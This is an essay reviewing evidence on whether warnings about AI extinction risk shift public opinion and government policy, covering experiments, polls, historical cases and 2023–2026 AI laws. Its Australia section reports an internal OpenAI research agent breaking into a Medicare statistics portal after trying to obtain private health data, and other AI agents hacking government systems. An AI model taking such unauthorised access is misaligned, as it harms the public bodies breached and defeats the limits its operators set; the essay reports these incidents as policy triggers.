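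This bears on a long-running complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI is already causing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also finds the complaint largely unsupported, because attention to present harms has held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction. That attention might have grown faster without such talk, so the experiment is better evidence. However, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the experiment concerns individuals and does not show what happens to funding or regulators' attention. A regulator with few inspectors has to choose which risks they work on, even if the public can worry about both.

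In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues had people read longer texts, mainly to test whether describing AI in human terms affects readers' views. It made little difference. To check that one sitting could change anyone's mind at all, they gave another 100 Americans excerpts from three articles about severe dangers from AI, one of which compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. The 97 who passed a reading test came away with a worse view of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing.

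Hou and colleagues report the strength of this evidence as a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the answers are if people's views changed than if they didn't. It was about 147,000 for views on AI's effect on society and 37 for views on safety testing. These numbers don't measure how much views changed.

The result about society is more reliable than the one about testing, because participants answered the same question about society before and after reading. They answered different questions about safety testing each time, always in the same order, so they may have sounded less confident because the later questions were harder. The questions about losing control of AI, which come closest to catastrophic risk, produced no clear result. Hou and colleagues also compared these readers' answers only with their own earlier answers, although 718 other people had read more neutral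 texts about AI and could have served as a control group.

### The Harvard book talk

A warning may have more effect in person than on a screen. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, after which the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both before and after the event.

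Participants chose twice among seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly severe loss of human power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, and the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, although the median answer moved from the range around 50% to the range around 70%. The estimates of people who had heard a little about the subject before changed most, with nine of the 15 raising theirs and none lowering them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

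The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their median estimate before the talk was already 50%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, without the condition about unimpeded companies, gave a median of 5%. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed with the extinction statement, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. That left little room for an increase. After the talk, 96% agreed, and the share who agreed strongly had risen from 73% to 85%.

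Kestin and Soares had no control group, such as people surveyed before and after a talk on another subject. Some of the audience may have wanted to please the speaker, who was one of the two investigators, although the answers were anonymous. People who raised their estimates also tended to feel surer of them, and Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that these people had really changed their beliefs. That seems fair, but a good speaker could make people more worried and more certain about something false.

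Neither Hou and colleagues nor Kestin and Soares went back to their participants weeks later, so the effects may not have outlasted the day.

### Which messages people say would make them act

Campaigners usually want people to act, and the best-known test of which AI messages prompt action is less encouraging for those who warn about extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. They wrote 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them do something like sign a petition or contact a representative.

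Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle, and those about extinction scored lowest. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance is unlikely to explain the order. But each theme consisted of only three sentences, so a single unpopular one could pull down its score. The mental health theme scored poorly largely because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, people picked the theme as best about as often as worst. The extinction theme might also have scored differently with three other sentences.

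Trippenbach and colleagues say in their abstract that extinction came last across all demographics, which slightly overstates their results. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages but doesn't measure whether any of them works. Suppose a message about jobs would get 6% of readers to sign a petition and one about extinction would get 5%. If most people preferred the jobs message when they had to choose, the extinction message would score very low despite working nearly as well. It could get the same score if it persuaded nobody. To tell these cases apart, Trippenbach and colleagues would have needed to show each message to a separate group, show another group no message, and count the signatures from each.

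Their own focus groups give a reason to doubt the winning theme. People cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own employment with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A warning about AI and jobs may therefore lead some people to take a course rather than push for changes in AI policy.

All four authors work for organisations with an interest in campaigning. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala are at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to engage the public on AI risk; Jai Bhambra is at the campaign agency Blue State; and Rowan Emslie is at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They recommend the sort of public campaign that such organisations run. But they also say that warnings of mortal danger moved them personally, and they concluded that this argument doesn't persuade other people, which makes wishful thinking about the ranking less likely.

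They hope that pressure over everyday harms will lead to rules that also reduce the risk of extinction, such as safety tests before release and independent audits. They concede that it might lead only to age limits for chatbots. This seems a serious weakness in the plan. Talking about everyday harms might get more attention, but people would then ask for help with those harms rather than with the risk of extinction.

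### Why extinction came last

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the weak response to extinction. They rely most on terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s. According to the theory, people manage their fear of death by maintaining their self-esteem and their belief in their culture's view of the world, and reminders of death make them defend both more strongly. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that people told "everyone dies" will defend themselves by dismissing the message.

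In a typical experiment on the theory, some participants write about their own death and others about something else unpleasant, such as dental pain. Then they judge an essay that criticises their country. In 2010 Brian Burke and colleagues pooled 277 experiments and found that reminders of death had a fairly large average effect. But journals prefer to publish positive results, which can inflate such averages. In the most careful replication, reported in 2022, Richard Klein and colleagues had 17 laboratories repeat a well-known 1994 study, using 1,550 participants in total. The effect did not appear, whether or not the laboratories had advice from the original researchers.

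Defenders of the theory, including Pyszczynski, replied that many of the laboratories had recruited too few people, and that the effect returned in a reanalysis limited to laboratories that had larger samples and followed the original authors' advice. The effect may exist under narrow conditions, but that would still be a weak basis for predicting how the public will react to a news story.

Even if the theory is right, it fits these results poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, yet they scored higher than messages about extinction. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, warnings of catastrophe raised concern, whereas under the theory readers should have become defensive and dismissed them. Tannenbaum and colleagues' review of fear appeals is also evidence against the theory. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of the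 effect for AI.

Their next explanation is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how much something will grow if it keeps doubling. Something that doubles every six months grows about a thousandfold in five years, and most people guess far less. This bias could well lead people to think dangerous AI is further off than it is, and so make a scenario like *AI 2027* seem absurd. It's less clear why it should matter for a one-sentence message that doesn't require anyone to project growth.

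The last explanation is the self-reference effect, in which people remember information better when they connect it with themselves. Most people have a job or know a child, but nobody has experienced a hostile superintelligence. This fits the top of the ranking, and it agrees with Bean and colleagues' finding that people took a risk more personally when a map marked their own position. But mental health and inequality also affect people personally, and they scored poorly. The original research tested memory for words, which is very different from signing petitions.

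Trippenbach and colleagues also have to explain why warnings of nuclear war moved people. They cite *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on the United States, as a warning that worked. They argue that nuclear war was not abstract at the time, because everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions remembered bombed cities. This explanation is plausible, though they came up with it after the fact. If it is right, warnings of extinction from AI would be more effective once people had seen AI do serious damage.

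The survey didn't test two simpler explanations. People may have ranked extinction last because they thought it unlikely, or because a petition seemed a feeble response to it. A small study offers a hint of the second. For *Risk Denial in the Age of AI*, Meier, Fragnière and Dubosson (2026) interviewed 13 people about AI and asked them to imagine a cyberattack that disrupted daily life. Many felt powerless and saw the rise of AI as inevitable. The researchers call this passive acceptance and link it to risk denial, which they attribute partly to normalcy bias. Witte's account of fear appeals suggests instead that the feeling of powerlessness causes the denial. If so, giving people something useful to do might help more than correcting a bias. The study is too small to show which explanation is right, and it had no control group.

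### Concern since 2023

Pollsters change their questions so often that most of their figures are hard to compare, but YouGov and Pew Research Center have each repeated one question. YouGov asks Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. It asked more than 20,000 people in April 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and roughly 2,000 that November (YouGov). The later figures come from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*, YouGov (2025) and YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Pew asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited (*Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026).

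| Year | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | | 37% |
| 2022 | | 38% |
| 2023 | 46% in April, 43% in November | 52% |
| 2024 | 36% late in the year | 51% |
| 2025 | 37% in March, 43% in June | 50% |
| 2026 | 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives in September | 52% |

YouGov polls people who have signed up to take surveys. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) leaves such polls out of its comparison because they can be badly wrong. If the error stays about the same from one poll to the next, the trend is still informative. Differences of 3 or 4 points between polls of about 1,100 people could easily be due to chance.

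The YouGov figures don't show any lasting effect of the extinction statement. The statement made headlines around the world at the end of May 2023, yet concern was slightly lower in November than in April and lower again a year later. A rise that lasted only a few weeks would not appear in the table. Concern may also have been unusually high already in April, because that poll came less than two weeks after the pause letter.

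In Britain, by contrast, YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports a sudden rise, after six years of tracking, in the share of people who named AI as a top threat to human survival. The extinction statement was in the news, but so was ChatGPT, which millions of people had started using over the previous months, and nobody can separate the effects of the two. The same is true of Pew's jump from 38% to 52%, because ChatGPT spread, GPT-4 came out and both famous warnings appeared between those two surveys.

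Overall concern about AI in Pew's polls hardly changed for three years after 2023, although the warnings continued and AI became far more capable. But concern kept rising among people under 30.

Industry figures issued more warnings in September 2026, and polls soon followed, including those reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). A poll taken after a warning can't show what people would have said the week before. Since 2023, concern about extinction has risen 19 points among liberals and not at all among conservatives, though both could hear the same warnings, which suggests that warnings alone don't explain the rise. Perhaps liberals have come to associate AI with a president they oppose, whose administration has favoured the industry.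 If so, a warning's effect depends partly on the listener's politics.

The highest figures come from asking whether people are concerned that AI could threaten humanity. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were concerned in September that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. This isn't directly comparable with YouGov's 43% the year before, because "could potentially threaten" is much weaker than "will cause the end of", and Quinnipiac polls by telephone. Concern was also high in Britain when the wording was similarly weak, with 75% telling YouGov they were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. Roser takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk to human survival. That may be true, but people can also be very concerned about an outcome they think extremely unlikely,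 because it would be terrible.

### Incidents and people's own use of AI

Interest in AI regulation seems to follow incidents more than warnings. Trippenbach and colleagues looked at Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked with the statement in May 2023, from a very low base, and the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November made little difference. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, then rose when newspapers reported on the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. They warn that search data is volatile and doesn't predict lasting involvement.

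Some pollsters think a crisis may be what makes AI a more important issue to voters. Kobe Yank-Jacobs raised this worry in a conversation published by The Argument. His colleague compared AI to abortion, where polls did not show how much the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until after it happened.

People may also respond to slower changes around them. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). That rise is larger and faster than any change in Pew's series since 2023. But YouGov found that the share of workers who expected job losses in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, so Quinnipiac's respondents may have been thinking of other people's jobs.

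People who use AI regularly are more positive about it. In YouGov's June 2025 poll, 51% of those who used AI tools at least weekly expected AI to have a positive effect on society, compared with 26% of all Americans. The more likely reason is that people who already like AI use it more, not that using it makes them less worried. Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 33% to 49% in two years, and Pew's measure of concern did not change over the same period. If using AI made people much less worried, average concern should have fallen, unless something else was pushing it up.

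Knowing about AI also doesn't seem to reassure people about extinction. In late 2024, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% overall. This may be partly because people who worry about AI read more about it.

### Policy support, salience and action

People who see AI as risky are more likely to favor rules that put safety first. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Participants chose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. The researchers randomly varied each proposal's goal, who would be in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Participants chose proposals that put safety ahead of innovation 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first. The gap was widest among those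 who thought AI was risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally. In China, the gap was not statistically significant.

Lundgren and Tallberg did not warn anyone, so they can't show that raising people's concern would change which rules they support. A cautious person might both worry about AI and prefer strict rules for everything. But the results make it less likely that people need a warning about extinction before they accept safety rules.

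American polls suggest the same. Quinnipiac found 86% support for independent safety standards for AI companies. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten want AI kept under human control. People seem not to want a ban, since CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) finds that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Support is already so high that more warnings can't add much to it.

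Warnings could still raise AI's salience, meaning how high it ranks among the problems people think important. A voter who tells a pollster that she wants safety standards may choose her candidate entirely on rents and petrol prices. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below several other problems, including war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. In April 2023 YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more Americans than AI did.

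Gallup has asked Americans for decades to name the country's most important problem, and hardly anyone named AI in the first years after ChatGPT's release. An open question like this is the best way to track salience because it doesn't prompt people to think of AI. The polls of late 2026 that asked about AI directly found widespread concern, but they can't show whether AI now ranks higher among the problems people name unprompted.

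There is the least evidence about action, and most of it concerns dangers other than catastrophic AI risk. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42% of people in a British survey deliberately limited how much AI they used, largely because of privacy and security. A person who doesn't share her medical records with a chatbot has taken protective action, because she has reduced a risk to herself, but the risk of extinction doesn't depend on whether she uses a chatbot.

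### Whether people tire of AI warnings

YouGov's figure for concern fell from 46% in April 2023 to 36% in late 2024. People may have grown tired of hearing about AI doom. Other possible explanations are that the first shock of ChatGPT had worn off, that newspapers had moved on to other subjects, or that people had noticed nothing terrible had happened. Concern was back at 43% by June 2025, so any fatigue was not permanent. Pew's figure stayed flat, perhaps because people stopped responding to new warnings or because nearly everyone inclined to worry was already worried by 2023.

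Polls can't settle this because they measure only the level of concern, not how people respond to each new warning. Van Dijcke and colleagues could detect fatigue in Ukraine because they had measured the response to every alert. For AI warnings, a researcher would have to warn the same people repeatedly and compare them with people who had heard fewer warnings. The experiments described above all measured the effect of a single session, and Hou and colleagues leave the effects of repeated exposure to later work.

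The experiment would not be very difficult. A researcher could recruit 6,000 adults, divide them randomly into four groups, and send each group one message a week for twelve weeks:

- ordinary news about AI, with no warning
- the same warning about extinction every time
- a warning with new evidence each time
- a warning with new evidence and something specific to do

In the thirteenth week, everyone would get the same new warning, for instance that a certain model had failed a safety test. If people who had already received twelve warnings responded less to it than people who had read only ordinary news, that could be a sign of fatigue. They might also respond less because they were already as worried as they could be. To tell these explanations apart, the researcher would measure everyone's concern shortly before sending the warning and record who opened it. Tired readers would probably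 leave it unopened, while very worried readers would want to know what had happened.

No warning should predict that something will happen before the experiment ends, since a failed prediction would introduce the cry-wolf effect. Every group would have to answer the same number of surveys, because a question about extinction is a small reminder of it. The researcher would also have to track who dropped out, since the people most tired of the warnings would be the most likely to leave.

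The surveys would measure belief by asking for a probability, concern by asking for a rating of worry, policy support by offering a choice between proposed rules, and salience by asking, without mentioning AI, what the country's most important problem is. To measure action, the researcher would count how many participants sent a letter to their representative through a link or gave away part of their fee, rather than ask what they would do. With 1,500 people in each group, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in letter-writing from 5% to 3%.

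Comparing the two groups that got warnings without instructions would also test the illusory truth effect. If twelve copies of one warning raised people's estimates as much as twelve pieces of new evidence did, people would be responding to familiarity.

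## Whether governments act on warnings about AI

Governments can ignore a danger that worries most voters and act on one that few have heard of. Warnings about AI could therefore alarm the public without changing policy.

A warning can lead to a law in several ways. It can make voters both worry about an issue and give it high priority, so that politicians feel they have to respond. Scientists can persuade ministers or legislators directly, with little public involvement. Or officials may set the warning aside and return to it when an accident or attack makes them look for a response.

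### Windows and focusing events

In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon described how issues reach a government's agenda. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) explain in *During Disaster* that he pictured three mostly separate streams: problems competing for officials' attention, policies that somebody has already worked out, and politics (who holds power, what interest groups want and what officials think the national mood is). New laws become likely when someone brings a problem, a policy and favourable politics together during a brief "window".

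On this account, a warning only points out a problem. The 2023 extinction statement, for example, proposed no measures, so an official who found it convincing still had to find a policy elsewhere.

Kingdon thought that problems often need a push before officials notice them. He called this push a focusing event, which could be a disaster, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience. In 1997 Thomas Birkland narrowed the term to sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or suggest future harm. The harm also has to fall on a particular place or group, and officials and the public have to learn of the event at almost the same time. He calls these "potential" focusing events because nobody can know beforehand whether one will change anything.

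Dramatic events sometimes lead to new laws, but many change nothing. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, Congress ended a long deadlock and passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings get enormous attention in the United States but seldom lead to new policy, because each side uses the attention to promote its own account of the problem. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research that a single event seldom creates an opportunity for policy change, and that experience usually has to build up over several events. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, concludes that events can break deadlocks or speed up existing trends, but do not create policies by themselves.

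Some AI dangers don't fit this definition well. COVID-19 dominated the agenda in Congress, but DeLeo and colleagues argue that it wasn't a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because it wasn't sudden or confined to one place and did not surprise experts. If people lost control of AI gradually, over months and in many countries, the event might resemble the pandemic more than an oil spill.

### What voters reward

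Elected officials have little to gain at the polls from preventing a disaster. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in 3,141 American counties from 1988 to 2004, controlling for lasting differences between counties and national swings between elections. The president's party did better where the government had spent more on disaster relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and firefighter training, won no extra votes on average, though Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar of it prevented about $15 of damage.

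They suggest several possible reasons without testing them. Relief mostly arrives as payments to individuals, whereas everyone shares the benefit of a flood wall. Relief also makes the news, while a flood wall may not prove useful until years later, under another president. Nobody can see the damage the wall prevented, and voters may care little about the future.

Voters probably failed to reward preparedness because they didn't notice its benefits. Short-sightedness can't be the whole explanation, because Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of preparedness prevents more than $7 of damage within a single election cycle. Even voters who thought only about the next four years therefore had good reason to reward it. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes supporting evidence from a later study, which found that people oppose such spending because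 they lack information about its advantages, not because they have never been through a disaster.

This is mildly encouraging for people who warn about AI, since they can supply information but not experience. However, the benefit would be even harder to see, because a government that helped prevent a worldwide AI catastrophe could not point to a neighbouring country that had suffered for failing to prepare. Voters in the polls favour safety rules for AI, so backing such rules may not hurt politicians, but it may not win them votes either.

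### *The Day After* and nuclear policy

Trippenbach and colleagues cite the television film *The Day After* as a warning that worked, but there is little evidence that it changed opinion or policy. About 100 million Americans watched it on November 20, 1983. Groups that wanted a freeze on nuclear weapons organised viewing parties, while supporters of nuclear deterrence feared that the film would frighten the public into demanding bad policies.

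Overpeck (2012), in *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'*, concludes that *The Day After* drew many people into the debate about a nuclear freeze but had little effect on opinion about it. By 1982, as many as eight in ten Americans already supported a freeze, so support could not grow much. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, report telephone surveys from just before and just after the broadcast, and a check of messages to the White House, Congress and antinuclear groups. The film didn't change views on nuclear arms or start a new movement. People rallied around President Reagan, though many had expected the film to damage his policies.

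*Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989), which Trippenbach and colleagues cite, did find effects. Schofield and Pavelchak surveyed households two weeks before the film and again afterwards. In the second survey, nuclear war was more on people's minds and more people intended to do something to oppose it, especially if they had watched. But people also felt less able to make a difference, and Kim Witte worried about frightening messages that have this effect. The survey did not measure whether people acted on their intentions.

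Many of these changes also appeared among people who hadn't watched. Schofield and Pavelchak credit the publicity around the film, but other news could have had the same effect. Three days after the broadcast, the Soviet Union walked out of talks on nuclear missiles in Europe.

The film may have had more influence on policy through one viewer, Ronald Reagan. He watched a tape at Camp David on October 10 and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed" (Reagan, 1983, *Diary Entry*). Kingdon would have counted this as a policymaker's personal experience. But in the same entry, which Mental Floss quotes at more length, Reagan concluded that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to prevent a nuclear war. New American missiles arrived in West Germany that November as planned. Gizmodo reads the diary as showing that Reagan thought the film supported his existing policy.

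American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination* describes a more favourable reading by the political scientist Beth Fischer. She argues that by January 1984 Reagan was softening his language because he had come to fear that confrontation could get out of control. She lists the film among the causes, along with the Soviet shooting down of a Korean airliner in September 1983. The National Security Archive also points to the Soviet reaction to Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in early November that the Soviet military nearly mistook for a real attack. Reagan was discussing that reaction with his national security adviser before the public had seen the film.

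The treaty that removed medium-range missiles from Europe was not signed until 1987, two years after Mikhail Gorbachev took power. Wittner notes in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that conventional wisdom credits Reagan's military build-up, but Gorbachev and other former Soviet leaders deny that it was the cause. With so many possible causes, nobody can show that the film contributed to the treaty.

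### Ozone and the Montreal Protocol

The link between the ozone warnings and policy is much better documented. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Like warnings about AI, their warning rested on theory, since nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone.

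The public responded first. Many Americans stopped buying aerosols, and at least one large manufacturer dropped CFCs in 1975, before any government required it. After the National Academy of Sciences supported the theory in 1976, the United States banned most CFC sprays. This was easy because companies could use other gases or a hand pump. Interest then faded, and manufacturers kept using CFCs in refrigeration and foam.

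In May 1985 the British scientists Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40%. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. The discovery looks like a clear example of a focusing event.

Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, disagreed. He later wrote that the negotiators had deliberately not discussed the ozone hole because scientists had not yet established its cause. Aircraft collected the decisive measurements over Antarctica in August and September 1987, and the researchers announced their results about two weeks after the signing. Governments had also agreed on the Vienna Convention, a framework for cooperation, two months before Farman and his colleagues published.

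According to Benedick, experts mostly persuaded officials directly, using models of the atmosphere and estimates of future skin cancer. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, also helped by supporting international limits in 1986. Other scholars, including the political scientist Karen Litfin, think the ozone hole changed the mood of the talks even if nobody discussed it formally. That seems likely, since the negotiators all knew about it. In 1990, after scientists had established the cause of the hole, governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely.

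Historians can trace how the ozone warnings led to policy, from a specific chemical to a measured loss of ozone and then to tighter limits. Industry could also make money from replacement chemicals. By contrast, a government that restricts advanced AI asks companies to give up the product itself, or at least delay it.

### After the expert statements of 2023 and 2025

Governments took several steps on AI safety in the months after the pause letter of March 2023 and the extinction statement of May. In July the White House obtained voluntary safety promises from seven AI companies. On October 30 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Two days later Britain opened the Bletchley Park summit, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging that AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

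There is some direct evidence that the warnings mattered. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, responded publicly to the extinction statement by saying that his government was looking very carefully at the issue, and he announced the summit about a week later. But both he and the White House had met the heads of leading AI companies before the statement came out. ChatGPT's popularity would probably have put AI on any government's agenda anyway. The European Union had proposed its AI Act in 2021 and was adding rules for general-purpose models before the extinction statement appeared.

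Biden, like Reagan, watched a film at Camp David. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had seen a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI, and had come away with more to worry about. The film can't reasonably be credited with the order, but it is also hard to say how much credit the scientists deserve.

Voters probably had little to do with President Biden's order on AI, since the issue's salience was still low. Experts more likely persuaded officials directly. This worked quickly, but the results were fragile. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, and few voters seemed to mind. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research that elites and institutions mostly decide an issue when the public cares little about it. Under those conditions, a new president can undo what scientists persuaded the previous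 one to do.

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines" that AI must not cross. A month later the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Governments did not adopt the ban. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and Australia dropped its plan for mandatory rules. Governments made these decisions mainly for economic reasons, and the decisions show that a long list of famous signatories isn't enough to outweigh those reasons.

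### Declarations, bills and laws

Governments can respond to a warning with a declaration, a bill or a law, and news reports often make these sound alike. A declaration records what its signatories intend, but nobody can punish them for ignoring it. A bill has no legal force unless a legislature passes it.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law, in force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days |
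| New York's RAISE Act | Law, takes effect January 1, 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Law, takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar to the other two, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill in the US Congress | Would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development |
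| Australia's safeguards | Government plan, with legislation due in 2027 | A regulator, independent evaluation of models, rapid incident reports |
| Paris Call | Declaration | Outside testing "where appropriate", shared alerts about serious incidents |
| UN Secretary-General's appeal | Appeal | Asks countries for a global framework within a year |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) sets out the New York and California duties, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois audits, the first that any state has required. All three states passed their laws without a catastrophe to prompt them. Experts fairly clearly influenced California's law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill in September 2024, although Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had supported it, and asked a group of academics for advice. Their report of June 2025 recommended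 more transparency and a system for reporting incidents. Newsom signed SB 53, which includes both, in September 2025. The superintelligence statement can't have been a cause, because it came out in October 2025.

These laws place binding but fairly modest duties on companies. They mostly require a developer to publish its safety plan, follow it and report serious failures. No official has to approve a model before its release.

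Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a far more ambitious bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. The ban resembles what the October 2025 signatories wanted, but the bill followed months of incidents as well as their statement, and Congress has not passed it. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Congress passes only a small share of the thousands of bills introduced in each two-year term, so a bill is much better evidence of what its sponsors believe than of what the government will do.

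Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports. The red lines that the September 2025 signatories wanted by the end of 2026 were evidently still far off. Declarations can still be useful, as the Vienna Convention set no limits on CFCs but gave governments a place to negotiate them.

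### Australia and the Medicare breach

Australia offers the best comparison of responses to a warning and to an incident, because the same prime minister responded to both. In 2024 Anthony Albanese's government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, but it dropped them in December 2025. In *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) call this a major reversal. The government also ruled out a separate AI act and chose to rely on existing laws, according to MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan*.

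Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that on June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance system. The agent had already tried and failed to get private data from another health agency. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Albanese said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

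On November 10 he announced a regulator for AI safety. As Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports, companies will have to let independent evaluators examine their models, maintain security controls and quickly notify the government of incidents, or face significant penalties. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the breach. One was to consider requiring companies to report misaligned behaviour by their models, and another proposed a new offence of failing to prevent a model from doing harm.

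White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* presents these measures as the government's response to the breach. That is mostly fair, but it omits the government's earlier steps. On July 15, before officials knew about the breach, Albanese announced an Office of AI and mandatory rules for large data centres, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026). The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that the government was already talking more about tighter regulation and preparing AI laws for 2027.

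However, the July plans dealt with other issues. The data centre rules covered power and water, and SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (2026) lists copyright, education, the workforce and energy as the framework's concerns. The breach seems to have influenced the content of the coming laws more than the decision to introduce them. This fits well with Birkland's view that events speed up existing trends.

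The Australian government had other reasons to be tough on AI companies. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) describes a growing backlash against data centres and a dispute over whether companies may train chatbots on songs and books. Henry Fraser, who studies technology law in Queensland, told Reuters that local politics favoured action even if it risked a quarrel with Washington. The breach was also one of several. OpenAI agents had got into at least four Australian government websites, and other companies' models had hacked systems too. This agrees with the research on how opportunities for policy change arise.

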